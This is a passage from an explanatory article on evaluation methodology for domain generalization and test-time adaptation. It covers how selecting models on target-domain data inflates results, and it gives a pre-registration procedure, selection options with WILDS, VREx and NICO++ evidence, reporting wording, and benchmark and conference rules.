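In the first three comparisons, selecting without labels can put the other method ahead. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, EATA leads under one label-free rule but not the other. On CIFAR-100-C, both rules put the same method ahead as oracle selection does. A claim that one adaptation method beats another is therefore incomplete without the dataset and the selection rule.

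The effect is largest in two situations. In the first, models score well on the validation data by relying on a feature that fails on the target, as with CelebA, Colored MNIST and the altered mortality data. In the second, some settings break the network and the label-free rule fails to detect this, as with SND in domain adaptation and entropy in test-time adaptation. The second situation doesn't depend on misleading features, so it can arise even when the target is not very different from the training data.

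When neither applies, the effect tends to be small. Yu and colleagues, for example, measured gains of at most 1.26 points on DomainNet and NICO++. On ImageNetV2, a new collection of ordinary photographs, EATA lost only 0.2 points when Cygert and colleagues selected by source accuracy instead of the oracle. Even with the oracle, EATA was only 0.2 points better there than the unadapted network, so better selection could add very little.

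## Designing and reporting an evaluation that keeps target data out

A target score can influence a study as soon as a researcher sees it. The surest protection is to look at the target only after making and recording every choice that the score could influence.

### A procedure for a new study

1. Name the target domains, the performance measure and the honest selection rule, including how the rule picks a checkpoint within each run.
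2. Set the range of every hyperparameter, with a reason for each range, and the number of random draws and repeats.
3. Give ERM and every other baseline the same rule, draws and repeats. Search the settings that methods share, such as the learning rate, separately for each method.
4. Save these decisions in a dated file and switch off any display of target accuracy.
5. Run the searches, apply the rule and record which candidate it picks for each method.
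6. Score the recorded picks on the target. This is the main result, however disappointing.
7. Score the candidates that the declared oracle rule is allowed to query, and report the oracle result beside the main one.
8. Publish the selection script and every candidate's scores. Label any later change to the method as exploratory and keep the original result in the paper.

Researchers select models without target data before they run the oracle selection, because the oracle needs target scores for many candidates. A researcher who had already seen those scores would know which target-free selection rule gives the better result when choosing one.

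It is easy to carry out only part of step 3. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. They chose most settings using ERM and reused them for three other methods, then searched three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM. Reusing settings saves computation, but those settings may suit ERM best, and only CORAL and IRM got the extra search. The three methods generally failed to beat ERM, and the reused settings could be part of the reason.

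Published baselines can also be too weak. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of two WILDS datasets, found that minor hyperparameter changes raised the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on the satellite images of FMoW. If researchers tune a new method carefully and copy the old baseline figure, the new method gets credit for tuning that would have helped the baseline too. The same study found that each performance measure needs its own cross-validation, so step 1 has to name the measure.

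Using the target data only once is harder when each domain serves as the target in turn. The VREx paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), points out that a sound evaluation on PACS is impossible after someone has examined results on any of its data. Suppose a researcher develops a method with sketches as the target and looks only at results on photographs, art and cartoons. When photographs become the target, the results on them have already shaped the design. An automatic search can start afresh for each target, but the researcher can't, so the design has to be final before the first run on the dataset.

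### Where the tuning signal can come from

The first three options below let a researcher tune without target data. Withholding labels and testing on several targets only limit what a researcher can gain from tuning on the target, so they work best combined with one of the first three.

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | The target resembles the training domains | Can favor features that fail on the target |
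| A separate validation domain | The target differs from the training domains in a similar way | Labeled data that nobody can train on |
| Another dataset or task | Good settings carry over | Poor settings if the shifts differ |
| Withheld target labels, few submissions | The organizer keeps the labels secret | Little feedback for entrants |
| Several target domains | One setting has to suit all of them | More labeled domains |

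#### A separate validation domain

Most WILDS datasets include a validation set from domains that are in neither the training set nor the test set. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from different cameras, 323 in total. Koh and colleagues tuned ERM once on such a validation set and once on held-out data from the training domains. The table gives test performance in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses.

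| Dataset | New at test time | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on separate domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW | Years | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Amazon | Reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | Code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Using the separate domains never lowered accuracy on the test domains, but the evidence that they help is weak. The largest gain, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, has a standard error of about 2.5 points over ten runs, and the gains on iWildCam and FMoW are also less than two standard errors. On Camelyon17, using them also reduced accuracy at the familiar hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%.

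These results differ from those of DomainBed, where holding out a training domain for validation did worse than ordinary training-domain validation. Koh and colleagues suggest that WILDS may differ because it tends to have many more domains, while the few domains in DomainBed can be as different as cartoons and photographs. Even having many domains does not guarantee that validation performance predicts test performance well. Koh and colleagues consider their validation sets generally good guides, but *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam.

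A validation domain can also resemble the target so closely that selecting on it amounts to oracle selection. The clearest case is data from the target itself that is treated as a separate domain, such as last year's scans from the target hospital. On Colored MNIST, a validation environment where color indicates the wrong label 90% of the time has the same distribution as the target.

The validation domain doesn't have to be that close to the target to select the same model as the oracle. If color is wrong 40% of the time in validation, a model that follows color on a fraction $q$ of images and shape on the rest scores $75 - 15q$ percent there and $75 - 65q$ percent on the target. Both scores rank such models in the same order. If the researcher chose 40% because color fails on the target, knowledge of the target entered the study through the choice of validation domain.

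iWildCam's cameras were randomly assigned to the training, validation and test sets. The validation cameras are therefore no more similar to the test cameras than the training cameras are, and choosing a model on them uses no information specific to the test cameras. The results support a claim about new cameras from the same pool, but not about cameras on another continent.

The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues is an intermediate case because its validation site falls between the training sites and the target. This simulates having some information from a site closer to where the model will be used. In one experiment, they added noise to patients' admission weight. At the training sites, the noise tended to be higher for patients who died. It was unrelated to death at the validation site and tended to be lower for patients who died at the target. In one of the most extreme versions,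 selecting on the validation site raised ERM's AUROC from 0.209 to 0.492, which is still no better than chance. A paper with this design should state how the validation site relates to the target, since a user without such a site cannot expect the same result.

#### Another dataset or task

The VREx paper has two examples of tuning on one task and testing on others. In the first, simulated robots learned to move from noisy readings of their own state. The readings also included a noise-free copy of part of the state, multiplied by 1 and 2 in the two training domains and by 3 in the target domain. VREx's developers tried 12 combinations of penalty weight and starting time on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. They used the best combination unchanged on two other tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. VREx did better than IRM and ERM over ten runs of each.

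Nobody tuned on the walking or spinning tasks, so luck in the search cannot explain that result. But the developers had built the same kind of misleading feature into all the tasks, so the experiment shows only that settings carry over to a new task with a familiar kind of shift. It doesn't test whether they also carry over to a new kind of shift.

In the second example, the developers tuned their settings using the VLCS test domains, then applied them unchanged to PACS. They crossed out the VLCS results in their table because target accuracy had influenced those results.

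| Method | VLCS, used for tuning | PACS, settings carried over |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.56% | 70.60% |
| IRM | 72.54% | 70.91% |
| VREx | 73.30% | 71.07% |

VREx beat ERM by 1.7 points on VLCS and 0.5 on PACS. Tuning on the VLCS targets may have inflated the VLCS lead, or the method may suit VLCS better, and two datasets are too few to tell which. Either way, the PACS figure is the better guide to what someone else would gain.

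Settings chosen this way can transfer badly, as they did for EATA on ImageNet-C, so it is safer to tune on several other datasets and report which ones.

#### Withheld labels and limited submissions

Competition organizers can keep the target labels and score the entries themselves. In a 2022 competition on out-of-distribution generalization, each entrant's best development entry advanced to the final phase and the entrant could submit up to two more, according to rules quoted by a participant in the *PRINCE Out-of-distribution Generalization Challenge @ ECML-PKDD Forum*. Luck would inflate the best score by about 0.4 points among three equally good entries tested on 10,000 images, and by about 0.9 points among 20. Scores from the development phase may still reveal something about the target if they come from the same domain.

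Strict submission limits frustrate entrants when they also apply to the validation stage. In June 2025, a participant in UNICORN, a competition for medical AI models, objected to a limit of two validation submissions in total (cdancette, 2025, *Validation*). The participant had several versions of a model and no way to decide which to enter. The objection is reasonable, because a validation set is meant for comparing versions. An organizer with enough data could allow many submissions on a validation domain and very few on the target.

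In a laboratory working alone, a colleague can act as the organizer by withholding the target labels until the laboratory has recorded its selections. More elaborate systems, such as the reusable holdout, can limit the effect of chance over many queries, but they cannot prevent researchers from learning which features fail on the target.

#### Several targets, and the evidence from NICO++

Yu and colleagues recommend testing every trained model on more than one target domain, because one setting then has to suit all of them. In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues designed a dataset for this. It has more than 230,000 photographs in 80 categories, and every category includes the same ten kinds of context, such as grass, water or dim light. The standard test trains a model on four contexts and evaluates it on two new ones.

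They compared NICO++ with four older datasets. For 16 methods, they measured how much test accuracy varied over the last ten epochs and over three random seeds, and how much accuracy rose when selection used target data. The last column below averages their figures for the 16 methods.

| Dataset | ERM, standard deviation over epochs | ERM, standard deviation over seeds | ERM, gain from target data | Average gain, 16 methods |
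|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.83 | 0.58 | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| PACS | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2.66 | 1.64 |
| Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| NICO++ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

On NICO++, 15 of the 16 methods gained less from target data than on PACS. The exception was FACT, which gained 1.09 points on NICO++ and 0.52 on PACS. Dataset design can therefore reduce how much a researcher gains by selecting models on target data, even if nobody detects the selection.

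Selection rules are still necessary despite the reduction. In the benchmark's main results, ERM averaged 77.36% and the best method 79.22%, a lead several times larger than ERM's gain from target data. But six of the other 18 methods were within 0.39 points of ERM, so selecting models on target data could still change their order.

Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the stability to low "concept shift", their term for how often the correct labeling rule changes between domains. They measured less concept shift in NICO++ than in the other datasets they compared. But concept shift can't be the whole explanation, because DomainNet scored higher than VLCS on one of their two measures but had a much smaller gain from target data. The number of test images and the use of two targets at once probably matter too.

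A dataset designed for low concept shift avoids conflicts between domains, so it can't be used to test whether a method handles them. Testing that still requires a task like Colored MNIST, with both selection rules reported.

### Wording the results

A good results table puts the honest result first, names the selection rule in every row and gives both methods the same rule. The DomainBed results for the reversed Colored MNIST target would look like this, in percent, with standard errors over three repeats of the whole search:

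| Selection rule | Settings tried per method | Target queries per search | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: held-out training-domain data | 20 | 0 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Oracle: labeled target data, last checkpoint | 20 | 20 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 29.8 ± 3.3 |

A sentence for the honest result could be:

> With settings chosen on held-out training-domain data, IRM scored 10.2% on the reversed target and ERM 10.0%, so IRM brought no measurable improvement.

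And for the oracle result:

With settings chosen on labeled target data, IRM scored 58.5% and ERM 28.7%. IRM's search therefore produced models that did better on this target than ERM's, but finding them required target labels.

The oracle row gives the accuracy of the model in the search that did best on the test domain. It cannot support a claim such as "IRM improves accuracy on unseen domains by 30 points", which is about the accuracy a user will get. The abstract needs the same care as the table, because many readers see only the abstract.

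#### When only oracle results exist

Sometimes a researcher has only oracle results, perhaps because they come from an older project or because the method doesn't yet have a selection rule that avoids target data. The researcher should check the saved logs first. If they include each candidate's accuracy on held-out training-domain data, the researcher can apply a rule that uses no target data to the same candidates without training anything. If the search ranges or the method itself were tuned on target data, reselecting doesn't undo that, and the paper still has to disclose it.

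Without such logs, a matched oracle comparison still supports some conclusions. If the new method wins, its search found a model that did better on this target than the one found for the baseline, which is a reason to look for a selection rule that doesn't use target data. If the new method loses, its search produced nothing better than the baseline's model even with target labels to select by, and a wider search or a different method may be a better use of time.

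If the baseline used honest selection and the new method used oracle selection, the comparison doesn't support even those conclusions. The researcher should then either rerun the baseline with oracle selection or report the new method's accuracy without claiming that it beats the baseline.

### Rules in force in 2025 and 2026

Some benchmarks prohibit selection on the test set outright. MillionTrees, a benchmark for finding trees in aerial images, modeled its format on WILDS. In June 2026, the rules in MillionTrees' *Submissions* were:

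- Entrants must report at least three random seeds and must not use the test set "in any form for model training or selection".
- Standard entries must use an official validation set, and only to choose hyperparameters. Entrants may not add it to the training data afterwards.
- Standard entries may not use any other data, labeled or unlabeled.
- Non-standard entries, which appear separately, only have to follow the first rule.

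Entrants upload predictions, and the organizers score them. This makes the scoring uniform, but entrants who have access to the test labels can still calculate target results themselves.

The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), which covers data such as molecules and social networks, has a similar division. As of July 2026, its *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* reserve test labels for the final evaluation and validation labels for hyperparameter tuning, except on one dataset, where entrants may also train on the validation labels once they have fixed the hyperparameters.

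Conference rules are more general. In April 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked authors in its checklist (*PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*) to match their claims to how far their results can be expected to generalize. An oracle result presented as accuracy on unseen domains would not meet that requirement. In its guidelines for the 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of benchmark papers to assess whether the paper adequately addresses overfitting to the benchmark.

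Neither item mentions target domains, so a reviewer has to make the connection. Earlier checklists came closer in one respect. In an older checklist, NeurIPS asked authors to specify their hyperparameters and "how they were chosen". In 2021 NAACL, a language-processing conference, asked in its *Reproducibility Checklist* for the validation performance behind every test result. A more useful question for this field would be "Did any result on the target domain influence the settings, checkpoints or design, and did the baseline have the same help?"

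### Would strict rules stop early ideas?

One objection is that requiring researchers to solve model selection first could discourage work on good training methods, which may appear years before anyone knows how to select their models. Without target data for selection, IRM would have looked no better than ERM on the reversed Colored MNIST target, and reviewers might have rejected it. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" acknowledges that the timing of VREx's penalty, for which it has only an untested rule, could be a serious practical problem.

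The procedure above has no such requirement. It calls for labeling the oracle result and reporting beside it a result selected without test-domain data, and a paper can argue openly that its contribution is the training method. The WOODS leaderboard includes results from both kinds of selection, with a note that using the test domain breaks the usual assumption but still gives insight into a method. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to credit authors for openly describing their work's weaknesses rather than mark them down for it.

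The objection is stronger against leaderboards such as MillionTrees, where even non-standard entries are not allowed to use the test set for selection. Results that depend on oracle selection cannot be listed there, although developers can still publish them elsewhere. A separate oracle category, with a fixed number of target queries and an oracle result for ERM, would let a leaderboard include these results without mixing them with those selected without the test set.
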